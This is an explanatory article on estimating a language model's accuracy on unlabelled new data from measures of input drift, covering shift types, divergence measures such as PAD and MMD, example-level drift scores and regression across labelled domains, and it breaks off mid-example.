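# Predicting a language model's accuracy on new data from drift in its inputs

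## Why might a change in a model's inputs reveal a change in its accuracy?

A text classifier gives each piece of text one label from a fixed set. An online shop might train one to mark electronics reviews as positive or negative. The shop then measures the classifier's accuracy, the share of reviews it labels correctly, on a few thousand electronics reviews that people have labelled by hand, and finds that it is, say, 91%. Later the shop starts selling books and receives book reviews without labels. It wants to use the old reviews, the new reviews and the old accuracy figure to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the book reviews.

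A model may lose accuracy when its inputs change because the new inputs can contain words it hasn't learned to interpret. Buyers praise a charger as "reliable" and a novel as "well-written", and a classifier trained only on electronics reviews may not recognize "well-written" as praise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied Amazon reviews like these in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They noted that vocabulary differs widely between products, so a classifier built for one product is likely to miss important cues in another. They also thought that one good classifier for all the products probably exists, because positive words stay positive whatever the product.

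Labeling some of the new data would give a direct measure of the model's accuracy on it. However, *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) points out that doing this continuously can be prohibitively slow and costly, particularly when the data changes gradually or when only a large sample would represent it. In some applications, labels arrive late regardless of budget. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a borrower may default months after the lending decision. Engineers therefore monitor the inputs and treat a change in them as a proxy for lost performance, although Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between the two as weak.

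Drift is a difference between the distribution of the training inputs (how often each kind of input occurs) and the distribution of the incoming ones. Dataset-level drift compares a whole evaluation dataset, such as all of this month's book reviews, with the training dataset and yields one number. Example-level drift compares a single incoming example with the training dataset, so it can vary within a batch. In the same batch of book reviews, a review of a handbook on home wiring might be similar to the electronics reviews in the training dataset, while a review of a poetry collection might be very different from them.

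Ben-David and colleagues formally define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a rule that gives the correct label for each input. Experimenters use the word more loosely to mean a source of text. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) treats each of 43 Amazon product categories as a domain and, in another experiment, each year of reviews. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a domain can be a city whose residents wrote the tweets. In-domain data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain data come from a different one. The accuracy drop is in-domain accuracy minus out-of-domain accuracy, in percentage points.

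### What changes and what stays fixed

P(x) is the probability of encountering an input x, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label for x. Researchers classify shifts in the data by which of these probabilities changes.

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Book reviews arrive among the electronics reviews, and an enthusiastic review still counts as positive.
- **Concept drift:** P(y|x) changes. The shop decides that lukewarm three-star reviews now count as negative, so the same text has a new correct label.
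- **Label shift:** the proportions of the labels, P(y), change, while the inputs that go with each label, P(x|y), do not. A faulty batch of headphones triples the share of negative reviews, and the complaints read as complaints always did.

The three-star example reflects a real difference between studies. Elsahar and Gallé count three-star reviews as negative, whereas Ben-David and colleagues discard them.

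Label shift can look like covariate shift or concept shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, but one January the model flags 5%. Pneumonia may look the same on an X-ray as it did before, but a patient with a cough is more likely to have it during an outbreak, so P(y|x) has risen. P(x) has changed too, because more of the X-rays come from sick patients. Unlabelled data reveal only P(x), which is why Lipton and colleagues call correcting for shift without labels impossible unless we assume something about what the old and new data have in common.

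Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but P(y|x) does not. This is a substantial assumption for text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways it can fail. The label may depend on something outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, or on information that a human reader would find in the text but that is missing from the list of numbers the language model converts it into. In either case, P(y|x) can change even though it would have stayed the same if x had included everything relevant. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept drift, a change in P(y|x), is the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real shifts. The reasoning below holds exactly under covariate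 shift, but under concept drift the estimates can fail with no sign of it in the inputs.

### Accuracy as an average over inputs

Let c(x) be the chance that the model is right on input x. The expected accuracy on a dataset of n examples is the average of these chances:

accuracy = [c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)] / n

The accuracy measured by labelling the n examples would vary around this value, and would vary less as n grows. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use the same identity for loss, a general score for how bad a prediction is. The overall loss is the expected loss at each input, averaged over inputs.

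Under covariate shift, the chance c(x) that the model labels input x correctly does not change. The model is frozen, so it gives x the same label as before, and the chance that this label is correct depends only on P(y|x), which covariate shift assumes is fixed. Accuracy can therefore change only if the mix of inputs changes.

Suppose the shop's classifier is right on 95% of short, blunt reviews and 75% of long ones that weigh good points against bad. If 80% of reviews are short and 20% are long, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%. Book buyers write longer reviews, so the mix shifts to 40% short and 60% long. Accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75 = 83%, even though the classifier is as accurate on each kind of review as before.

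The 8-point drop is the share of reviews that moved from one group to the other (40%) multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups (20 points). Drift alone indicates only how much the mix moved. If the classifier were 90% accurate on both groups, the same drift would not change its accuracy. With the original accuracies, a shift to 95% short reviews would raise overall accuracy to 94%. A drift measure (a number computed from the inputs alone that indicates the size of the drift) therefore needs to be paired with some labelled data, to show whether the model gets the increasingly common inputs wrong.

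Real gaps in accuracy can be as large as the invented one. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, models data as a mixture of domains whose proportions differ between training and use. In one of its tasks, classifying land use from satellite images, accuracy is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. If accuracy within each region held steady, overall accuracy would fall by a little over two percentage points for each 10% of images that came from Africa instead of the Americas.

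The two-group sum assumes that the model's accuracy on each group is already known. For inputs that hardly occurred in training, it isn't. Cai and colleagues separate this case out. Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job; trained on West Virginia, it is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both states, and split the change in loss into a sum of differences:

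- the loss on the shared distribution minus the loss on West Virginia's own distribution, both under West Virginia's relation between inputs and labels. It is large if Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict;
- the loss under Maryland's relation minus the loss under West Virginia's, both on the shared distribution. This is concept drift: the same kind of person is more or less likely to have a job in the other state;
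- the loss on Maryland's own distribution minus the loss on the shared one, both under Maryland's relation. It is large if Maryland has people of a kind that West Virginia lacked and the model does badly on them.

Labels from West Virginia and unlabelled data from Maryland are enough to work out the change in mix, but they don't help with concept drift. For unfamiliar people, we have to extrapolate by assuming that the model's chance of being right falls as inputs get further from the training data, and fitting the rate of that fall to whatever labels exist. Drift measures are useful when this assumption holds. Whether it does is an empirical question, because the identity doesn't require unfamiliar inputs to be hard for the model.

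New data is often easier or harder to predict than the training data. Koh and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. It was 75.4% accurate on new reviews from those categories. On categories absent from the training data, its accuracy ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards. Because some kinds of review are easier to rate, Koh and colleagues also trained models on the target categories themselves for comparison. On clothing reviews, such a model was 83.0% accurate, compared with 75.2% for the original. The accuracy drop on clothing is only 0.2 points by the usual definition, which compares the original model's accuracy on clothing with its accuracy on the categories it was trained on. This misses almost all of the effect of training on other products, which lowered accuracy on clothing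 by nearly 8 points, because clothing reviews are easier to rate.

### A guarantee from learning theory

Ben-David and colleagues gave the link between drift and accuracy its best-known mathematical form. They take a classifier h from some family of classifiers, for instance all those that add up a weight for each word. The source is the training domain, the target is the new one, and error is 1 minus accuracy. For a task with two labels:

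target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ

The source error is what the shop measured on its labelled electronics reviews.

Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs in the family. Measuring it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues prefer it to the more familiar variation distance because the variation distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because the variation distance also counts differences that don't affect any classifier in the family.

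The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint classifier, which is the classifier in the family that makes this sum smallest.

The proof has three steps. On the target, h can be wrong only where the best joint classifier is wrong or where h disagrees with it. By the definition of d, the rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, the two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these steps gives the bound. When d is estimated from finite samples, the bound includes a further term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.

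The bound does not assume covariate shift, since its λ term accounts for changes in the labelling rule. If the inputs stay the same but every correct label flips, the divergence is zero, yet a classifier with 9% error on the source has 91% error on the target. The bound still holds because any classifier's source and target errors sum to 1, which makes λ equal to 1. But computing λ requires target labels, which are missing here. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this, and for their sentiment data they assume that λ is small enough to ignore.

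Even when λ is known, the bound only limits how large the target error can be. With a source error of 9%, ½ d of 30% and λ of 2%, the target error is at most 41%, so true accuracy could be anything from 59% up. The divergence term covers the worst pair of classifiers in the family, and the drift may affect the shop's own classifier far less. In the experiments of Ben-David and colleagues, with clothing reviews as the target, the distance term alone was well above one half when the source was books or DVDs, and one half is the error rate of random guessing between two labels. They warn that their plotted bounds are "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error".

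Source domains further from the target led to higher target error, so the bound's ordering held up better than its numerical values. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020), a survey of divergence measures, calls divergence between domains a major predictor of performance in the new domain. This suggests estimating accuracy from the divergence without a guarantee, by replacing the coefficient of ½ and the unknown λ with a slope and an intercept fitted to cases where the accuracy is known. Such an estimate can be wrong in either direction, so it needs testing.

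### How to score an estimate of accuracy

Two scores measure the error in predictions of a model's accuracy on whole datasets. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference, so large errors count more. If three predictions are off by 1, 1 and 7 percentage points, the MAE is 3 points and the RMSE is about 4.1.

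Both numbers need to be compared with a baseline. The no-drop baseline predicts that out-of-domain accuracy equals in-domain accuracy, and it can be hard to beat. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on one domain at a time and tested it on others. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.04 points between product categories and 0.20 points between years. On a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by an average of 1.83 points between genres, with a standard deviation of 2.91. In many cases accuracy rose. The no-drop baseline would usually have been off by only a point or two.

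For single examples, the usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Because ROC AUC depends only on the order, halving every predicted chance of being right leaves it unchanged, even though the accuracy estimate from averaging those chances also halves.

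Predicted probabilities of being correct are calibrated when they match observed rates. For example, about 80% of the reviews with a predicted 80% chance of a correct label should have one. If the probabilities are calibrated on the incoming data, their average is the expected accuracy, by the identity above. But a model's own confidence scores are often badly calibrated, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that miscalibration is frequent under distribution shift, where the estimate matters most.

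How to fit the relation between drift and accuracy depends on which labels exist. Elsahar and Gallé use labelled evaluation sets from several domains. Each domain supplies one pair of numbers, its drift and its accuracy drop, and a regression line fitted to those pairs gives a prediction for a domain without labels. Probably more often, only the training domain has labels, and a single dataset gives a single pair, which is too few to fit a line. Chang and colleagues instead treat each labelled example as a data point, with its own drift and a record of whether the model was right. That yields thousands of points, but all of them are in-domain, and the regression has to extend to text unlike anything it was fitted on.

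## How is drift between training text and new text measured?

Either kind of regression requires a number for the drift. A survey by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues sorts drift measures into three families. Geometric measures represent each text or dataset as a vector (a list of numbers) and calculate the distance between two vectors. Information-theoretic measures compare two probability distributions, usually of words. Higher-order measures compare two whole collections of vectors, including how the vectors spread out around their average. The survey also places the proxy A-distance (PAD) in the higher-order family, although PAD is based on how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart.

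The vectors may be word counts or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text (768 numbers for BERT), and texts with similar content tend to get similar embeddings. BERT also computes an embedding for each word based on its context, so "light" gets different numbers in "a light laptop" and "the light went on".

The geometric measures are the simplest. For two vectors p and q:

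cosine distance = 1 − (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

Here p · q is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖p‖ is the length of p. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, and Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. All three take very little computation once the vectors exist. However, Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues warn that all distances look much the same in a space with many dimensions.

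### Comparing word frequencies

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the frequency of each word w in two datasets. If P is the distribution of words in the new data and Q the distribution in the training data:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln[P(w) / Q(w)]

Suppose we count only two words, "battery" and "plot". In the training reviews, "battery" makes up 90% of the occurrences, and in the new reviews the two words are equally common. The KL divergence of the new reviews from the training reviews is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If we swap the datasets, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, a reported value is hard to interpret unless we know which dataset came first.

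A worse problem arises when a word in the new data never occurs in the training data. Q(w) is then zero and the divergence is undefined. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that zero probabilities are common in word distributions. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence gets around them by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

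M(w) is zero only if the word is missing from both datasets, so the divergence is always defined. It is symmetric and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for datasets with no words in common.

For example, if training reviews consist half of "battery" and half of "great", and new reviews consist half of "plot" and half of "great", KL divergence is undefined because "plot" never appears in the training reviews. M gives "great" a probability of 0.5 and the other two words 0.25 each. Each dataset's KL divergence from M is 0.5 ln 2, so the JS divergence is about 0.35. That is half the maximum because half of the word occurrences match.

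The result also depends on which words we count. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* used the 10,000 most frequent words shared by all its domains. In the example above, this rule would leave only "great", and the divergence would fall to zero. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues removed stop words (very common words such as "the") and took the 10,000 most frequent words across the domains, which can include words that appear in only one domain.

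They also tested a cruder measure, term vocabulary overlap, which is the share of distinct words in the new data that also occur in the training data. It doesn't use word frequencies, and it falls as drift grows. All of these word-based measures take little compute, since they need only one pass through each dataset to count the words and then a sum over the vocabulary.

### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

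Word counts carry no information about word order. "Not good, just cheap" and "not cheap, just good" have the same counts. PAD can take account of any feature of the text that a classifier can learn, including word order. The idea is to train a domain classifier, which predicts whether a text comes from the training data or the new data, and to treat its success as a sign of drift. The procedure has four steps:

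1. Take equal numbers of texts from the two datasets and label each text with the dataset it came from.
2. Split the pool at random, and train the domain classifier on one part.
3. Measure its error E, the share of texts it gets wrong, on the other part.
4. Calculate PAD = 1 − 2E.

A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.5, which gives a PAD of 0. A classifier with 10% error gives 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and one that makes no errors gives 1.

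*Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2017) balances the datasets as in the first step. Otherwise, if 90% of the pool were training texts, a classifier that always predicted "training" would have an error of 10%, and PAD would be 0.8 even without drift. The split follows *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which trains linear classifiers with different settings on one half of the pool and uses the lowest error on the other half. Without a split, a flexible classifier could memorize the texts and seem to separate two random samples of the same dataset.

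When there are equal numbers of training and new texts, PAD also equals the gap between the fractions of each that the classifier labels "training". For example, if it labels 90% of the training texts and 10% of the new texts as "training", its error is 10% and the gap is 0.9 − 0.1, which is again 0.8. The divergence d in the learning-theory bound is a similar gap, but it concerns how often two classifiers disagree.

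The measure predates the 2010 paper. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, defines the A-distance as 2(1 − 2 × error), where the error is the lowest that any classifier in a chosen family can reach. The distance ranges from 0 to 2, and an error of 10% gives 1.6. Elsahar and Gallé leave out the factor of 2, as do Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, so readers need to check the scale before comparing values from different papers.

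Elsahar and Gallé's printed definition of E mistakenly has an extra "1 −" in front, which turns E into accuracy if the classifier outputs 1 for source texts. A perfect domain classifier would then have a PAD of −1. The PAD values they plot for sentiment data run from roughly 0.65 to 1, which fits the usual definition of E as the classifier's error.

PAD is called a "proxy" because finding the best classifier is infeasible. Ben-David and colleagues point out that even approximating the lowest error of a linear classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They instead trained a linear classifier to minimize a smoother score, which is easier. The trained classifier can't have a lower error than the best one on the same texts, so PAD tends to understate the distance.

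PAD depends heavily on which features the classifier receives, and a low PAD is a good sign only if those features keep the information needed for the task. Ben-David and colleagues compared *Wall Street Journal* articles with biomedical abstracts, using three million yes-or-no features of words and their contexts. PAD was 0.90 on the 0-to-1 scale, which corresponds to a classifier error of about 5%. When they used a random projection to compress the features to 200 numbers, PAD fell to 0.11, but the projection also destroyed information needed to label each word's part of speech. A model trained on the projected features mislabeled 56% of the biomedical words, compared with 25% for a model trained on the full features.

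Raw text has the opposite problem, because it contains differences unrelated to the task. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of finding names in newsgroup posts. The "To:" field is a strong clue to where a post came from, so it raises PAD, but it arguably doesn't affect whether a model can find the names.

They therefore propose PAD*, which applies the same test to the task model's own representation. They train the task model on the source data and freeze it. They then run texts from both datasets through it and collect the numbers in its last hidden layer, from which the model computes its label. They train a domain classifier on these numbers, and PAD* is 1 − 2E for that classifier. If the task model has learned to discard the "To:" field, the field no longer affects the result. However, PAD* requires access to the model's internals, and two models can have different values of PAD* for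 the same pair of datasets.

PAD and PAD* take a lot of computation because each pair of datasets needs its own domain classifier. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, for each pair, and tried eight combinations of settings. They recommend PAD when there are enough examples to train the classifier.

### Comparing two collections of embeddings

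Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures drift without a domain classifier. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) define it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* using functions that assign a number to each text. If two datasets come from the same distribution, any such function should have about the same average on both. MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function in a chosen class can produce.

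Searching through all the functions would be hopeless, but for some classes the answer has a simple formula. It uses a kernel, k(x, y), which gives the similarity of two texts. With x and x′ standing for training texts and y and y′ for new ones:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.6 between training texts, 0.5 between new texts, and 0.4 between a training text and a new one, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the new texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, all three averages would be about equal, and MMD² would be close to 0.

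A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which works on embeddings:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gretton and colleagues explain that with this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Other kernels give a weaker guarantee. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how often extreme values occur.

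The constant σ sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues kept their software's default of 0.05, at which two embeddings only 0.2 apart have a similarity of about 0.0003. When σ is much smaller than the usual distance between embeddings, almost every pair of texts has a similarity near zero, and MMD can barely distinguish near datasets from far ones. Their survey compared four kernels, but a value of σ that works well for one model's embeddings may not suit another's.

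When we estimate MMD² from samples, including each text's similarity to itself makes the estimate too high on average. Gretton and colleagues give an unbiased version that leaves out these self-similarities, and this version can be slightly negative when there is little or no drift.

The main drawback of MMD is that its computing time grows with the square of the number of texts. Comparing 1,000 texts with 1,000 others requires calculating about two million similarities, and comparing 100,000 with 100,000 requires 10,000 times as many. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) gives the computing time as proportional to N²d, where N is the total number of texts and d is the number of entries in each vector. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues kept the computing time manageable by sampling 1,000 sentences and averaging over three runs.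 Gretton and colleagues offer a variant whose computing time grows only in proportion to N, but it needs more texts to detect the same difference.

The survey also covers these measures:

| Measure | Family | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence | Information-theoretic | ln[Σ P(w)^α Q(w)^(1−α)] / (α − 1), which approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | Information-theoretic | The least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves |
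| CORAL (correlation alignment) | Higher-order | The sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, divided by 4d² |
| CMD (central moment discrepancy) | Higher-order | The distance between the two means, plus the distances between the variances and between higher moments, each scaled by the range of the data |

A covariance matrix records how much each entry of the embeddings varies and which entries vary together. CORAL stays the same if every embedding moves by the same amount, because this changes the mean but not the covariances. CMD also includes the mean. Both take much less computation than MMD on large datasets because they don't require computing a similarity for every pair of texts.

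The dataset-level measures all treat a dataset as a single domain. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues checked this assumption with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 if texts are much closer to their own dataset than to any other, near 0 if the datasets overlap, and negative if many texts are closer to a different dataset. Across three tasks and eight measures, the coefficients lay between −0.28 and 0.02. The datasets overlapped heavily, so a single number for each pair of datasets does not distinguish familiar texts from unfamiliar ones.

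### Measuring the drift of one text

JS divergence works badly for measuring example-level drift, where one text has to be treated as a very small dataset and compared with the training data. The word frequencies of a single text are sparse, meaning that almost all of them are zero. A 20-word review uses at most 20 words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

Suppose a review has only two content words, "battery" and "screen", each with a frequency of 50%. In the training data, they make up 1% and 2% of the content words. The JS divergence is 0.63 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69, because the other 97% of the training distribution consists of words that don't appear in the review. Replacing "battery" with "plot", which is 100 times rarer in the training data (0.01%), raises the divergence only to 0.65. Longer reviews also tend to have lower divergences simply because they contain more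 words.

Averaging the JS divergences of many short texts doesn't solve the problem. If we split a large dataset into two random halves, the JS divergence between the halves is near zero, but each short text in one half still has close to the maximum divergence from the other half.

Chang and colleagues propose three measures of example-level drift that avoid this. **Vocabulary drift** is the cross-entropy between the content words of a text and their frequencies in the training data. For a text with n content words w₁ to wₙ:

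vocabulary drift = −(1/n) Σ ln P_train(wᵢ)

P_train(wᵢ) is the word's share of all content words in the training data. The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, so it gives a mean log probability. With the minus sign, the score is the cross-entropy that the paper describes, and rarer words raise it.

The review with "battery" and "screen" scores −½(ln 0.01 + ln 0.02) = 4.26 nats. The one with "plot" and "screen" scores −½(ln 0.0001 + ln 0.02) = 6.56. Raising e to the power of each score shows how rare the words are in the training data. A typical content word in the first review makes up about one in 71 of the content words in that data, and a typical one in the second review about one in 707. The formula includes only words that appear in the review, so the rest of the vocabulary can't dominate the score.

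A single unseen word would still make the score infinite, because its training frequency is zero. Smoothing usually fixes this by giving unseen words a small positive probability. Chang and colleagues do not specify their smoothing method in the paper or in the instructions for their code, and the choice can change scores considerably. Suppose the training data contains a million content words, 50,000 of them distinct. Add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to every word's count, gives an unseen word a probability of about one in 1.05 million and a penalty of 13.9 nats. A fixed minimum probability of one in a billion gives a penalty of 20.7 nats. If a text has ten content words and one is unseen, its average is therefore about 0.7 nats higher under the second method. Scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same smoothing method.

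Chang and colleagues find the content words with spaCy, a software library that labels each word's part of speech. They keep nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections, and remove stop words. This keeps grammar out of the vocabulary measure, so changing a sentence from active to passive hardly affects its score, though using synonyms does. In one of their examples, a happy dog and an ecstatic beagle have high vocabulary drift even though the meaning is similar. They consider this useful because language models are often sensitive to word choice.

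**Structural drift** applies the same idea to grammar. The first step is to replace every word in the training data with its part of speech, so that "the screen is bright" becomes determiner, noun, auxiliary, adjective. The next is to count how often each tag follows each sequence of four tags, which gives a 5-gram model. For a new text with n tags:

structural drift = −(1/n) Σ ln P_train(tagᵢ | the four tags before it)

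The paper omits the minus sign here too. Padding markers fill the positions before the first word. A text needs at least two tags to receive a score.

Suppose the 5-gram model gives the four tags in "the screen is bright" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. The structural drift is −¼ ln(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.86 nats. If the last tag had a probability of 0.002, because adjectives rarely appear in that position in the training data, the score would be 2.01. The words themselves don't affect the score. Chang and colleagues give the examples "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" and "Usually, she is recognized by the audience", which share almost no words but have nearly the same structure.

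Counting sequences of five tags is feasible because there are so few tags. The Universal Dependencies scheme, which the paper uses to define content words, has 17, which allow about 1.4 million sequences, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words would allow more than 10²³. Chang and colleagues considered an existing measure that compares the grammatical trees of all pairs of sentences, but it is slow even on relatively small datasets.

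**Semantic drift** concerns words that appear in both the new text and the training data but with different meanings. In an electronics review, "light" usually describes weight, while in a book review it may describe an undemanding read. Vocabulary drift can't register the change because the spelling is the same. Chang and colleagues therefore compare embeddings:

semantic drift = (1/n) Σ D(wᵢ)

D(wᵢ) is the mean cosine distance between the embedding of wᵢ in the new text and each of its embeddings in the training data. If D is 0.4 for "light" and 0.2 for "chapter", a review with only these two content words has a semantic drift of 0.3. The embeddings are averaged over the last two layers of a RoBERTa model that has not yet been fine-tuned.

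Comparing each word only with itself helps separate the measure from vocabulary and structure, but also narrows it. "I saw the doctor" and "I took a trip to the hospital" have related meanings, which comparing matching words cannot detect. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a change in word meaning is only one type of semantic drift.

The three measures overlap, and the correlations between them range from 0.10 to 0.50 across the tasks in the paper. Even at 0.50, a straight-line fit to one measure accounts for only a quarter of the variance in another, so each can add information to a regression.

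The three measures of drift require different amounts of computation. Vocabulary drift needs a stored table of word frequencies and one lookup per word. Structural drift needs a table of tag sequences. Vocabulary and structural drift both need a part-of-speech tagger. Semantic drift requires running a language model once on every training text and on each new text as it arrives.

### Distances between embeddings of whole texts

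Another way to measure example-level drift is to compare whole texts. Chang and colleagues average the embeddings of all the words in a text, again over the last two layers of RoBERTa, to get one vector. They then calculate the mean cosine distance between this vector and those of all the training texts.

They measure embedding distance with RoBERTa both before and after fine-tuning. The distance before fine-tuning reflects general properties of the text, including its topic and style, and is the same whichever model we monitor. The fine-tuned distance uses the monitored model's own representation, which training has adapted to the task. The two distances differ much as PAD and PAD* do, and the fine-tuned distance, like PAD*, requires access to the model's internals. In their experiments, the fine-tuned distance ranked examples far better than any other measure but often gave poor estimates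 of accuracy.

Chang and colleagues note that their results for the pre-trained distance may be too optimistic, because every model they monitored started from the same RoBERTa model that produced the embeddings. The same caveat applies to semantic drift.

Calculating the mean distance directly takes a lot of computation. The example code in *Detect NLP data drift using custom Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, loops over every stored training embedding each time it scores a new sentence. Chang and colleagues derive a shortcut that gives exactly the same result from a single stored vector.

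Let u be the embedding of the new text and v₁ to v_m the embeddings of the training texts. Write û for u divided by its own length, so that û has length 1, and do the same for each v. The cosine of the angle between u and vⱼ is then the dot product û · v̂ⱼ. Because û is the same in every term, it can move outside the average:

mean cosine = (1/m) Σ (û · v̂ⱼ) = û · [(1/m) Σ v̂ⱼ] = û · v̄

The vector v̄ is the mean of the training embeddings after each is scaled to length 1, so the mean cosine distance is 1 − û · v̄.

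For example, the training vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) all have length 1, and their mean is (0.533, 0.6). If a new text has the vector (0.8, 0.6), its cosines with the three training vectors are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.787. The shortcut gives 0.8 × 0.533 + 0.6 × 0.6, which is also 0.787, so the distance is 0.213 either way.

One of the training sets in the paper's sentence-pair task has about 77,000 examples. Storing a 768-number vector for each would take about 59 million numbers, while storing v̄ takes only 768. The shortcut also works for semantic drift, with one mean vector for each word. The average distance between a whole new dataset and the training set is 1 minus the dot product of their mean vectors.

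Each embedding must be scaled to length 1 before the averaging, and v̄ must not be rescaled afterwards. In the example, v̄ has a length of 0.80, so even a text whose embedding points in exactly the same direction as v̄ has a distance of 0.20. The more varied the training texts are, the shorter v̄ is and the higher this minimum is. A distance of 0.20 therefore doesn't indicate drift by itself, and we need to compare it with the distances of in-domain texts.

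A weakness of this measure is that it depends on the training texts only through v̄, so two very different training sets with the same v̄ give every new text the same distance. Suppose half of the training texts are at (1, 0) and half are at (0, 1), so that v̄ is (0.5, 0.5). A new text at (1, 0) has the same embedding as half of the training texts, yet its distance is 0.5. A text halfway between the groups, at (0.71, 0.71), resembles none of the training texts but has a distance of only 0.29. The embeddings of a fine-tuned sentiment classifier may well form two such groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Replacing the cosine with a Gaussian kernel with a small σ would give the first text the smaller distance, but calculating it exactly would require all of the training embeddings, not just v̄.

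## How is accuracy predicted when several domains have labels?

None of these drift measures is in points of accuracy. A PAD of 0.85 between electronics reviews and book reviews could go with a drop of 2 points or of 20. But if the shop has labelled reviews from several other departments, it knows both the drift and the drop for each of them, and it can work out the conversion. Elsahar and Gallé use this procedure:

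1. Train the model on the source domain and measure its in-domain accuracy.
2. For each of the other labelled domains, calculate the drift from the training data and measure the accuracy drop.
3. Plot each domain as a point, with drift on the horizontal axis and accuracy drop on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line by least squares (the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points).
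4. Calculate the drift of the unlabelled domain and read the predicted drop off the line.

### A worked example with four domains

Suppose the shop has labelled test sets from four departments besides electronics. Their PADs from the electronics training data are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the classifier's accuracy drops on them are 2, 5, 6 and 9 points. The average drift is 0.75 and the average drop is 5.5. To get the slope, multiply each domain's deviation from the average drift by its deviation from the average drop, add up the four products, and divide by the sum of the squared deviations in drift:

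slope = 1.1 / 0.05 = 22

intercept = 5.5 − 22 × 0.75 = −11

The book reviews have a PAD of 0.85, so the predicted drop is 22 × 0.85 − 11 = 7.7 points. In-domain accuracy was 91%, which makes the predicted accuracy on books 83.3%.

All four points lie within 0.6 points of the line, so the fit looks precise. But any two points fit some line perfectly, and four points therefore leave little evidence about how far a new domain might fall from it. A 95% prediction interval allows for this. If new domains scatter around the line as the labelled ones do, intervals calculated this way contain the true drop 95% of the time:

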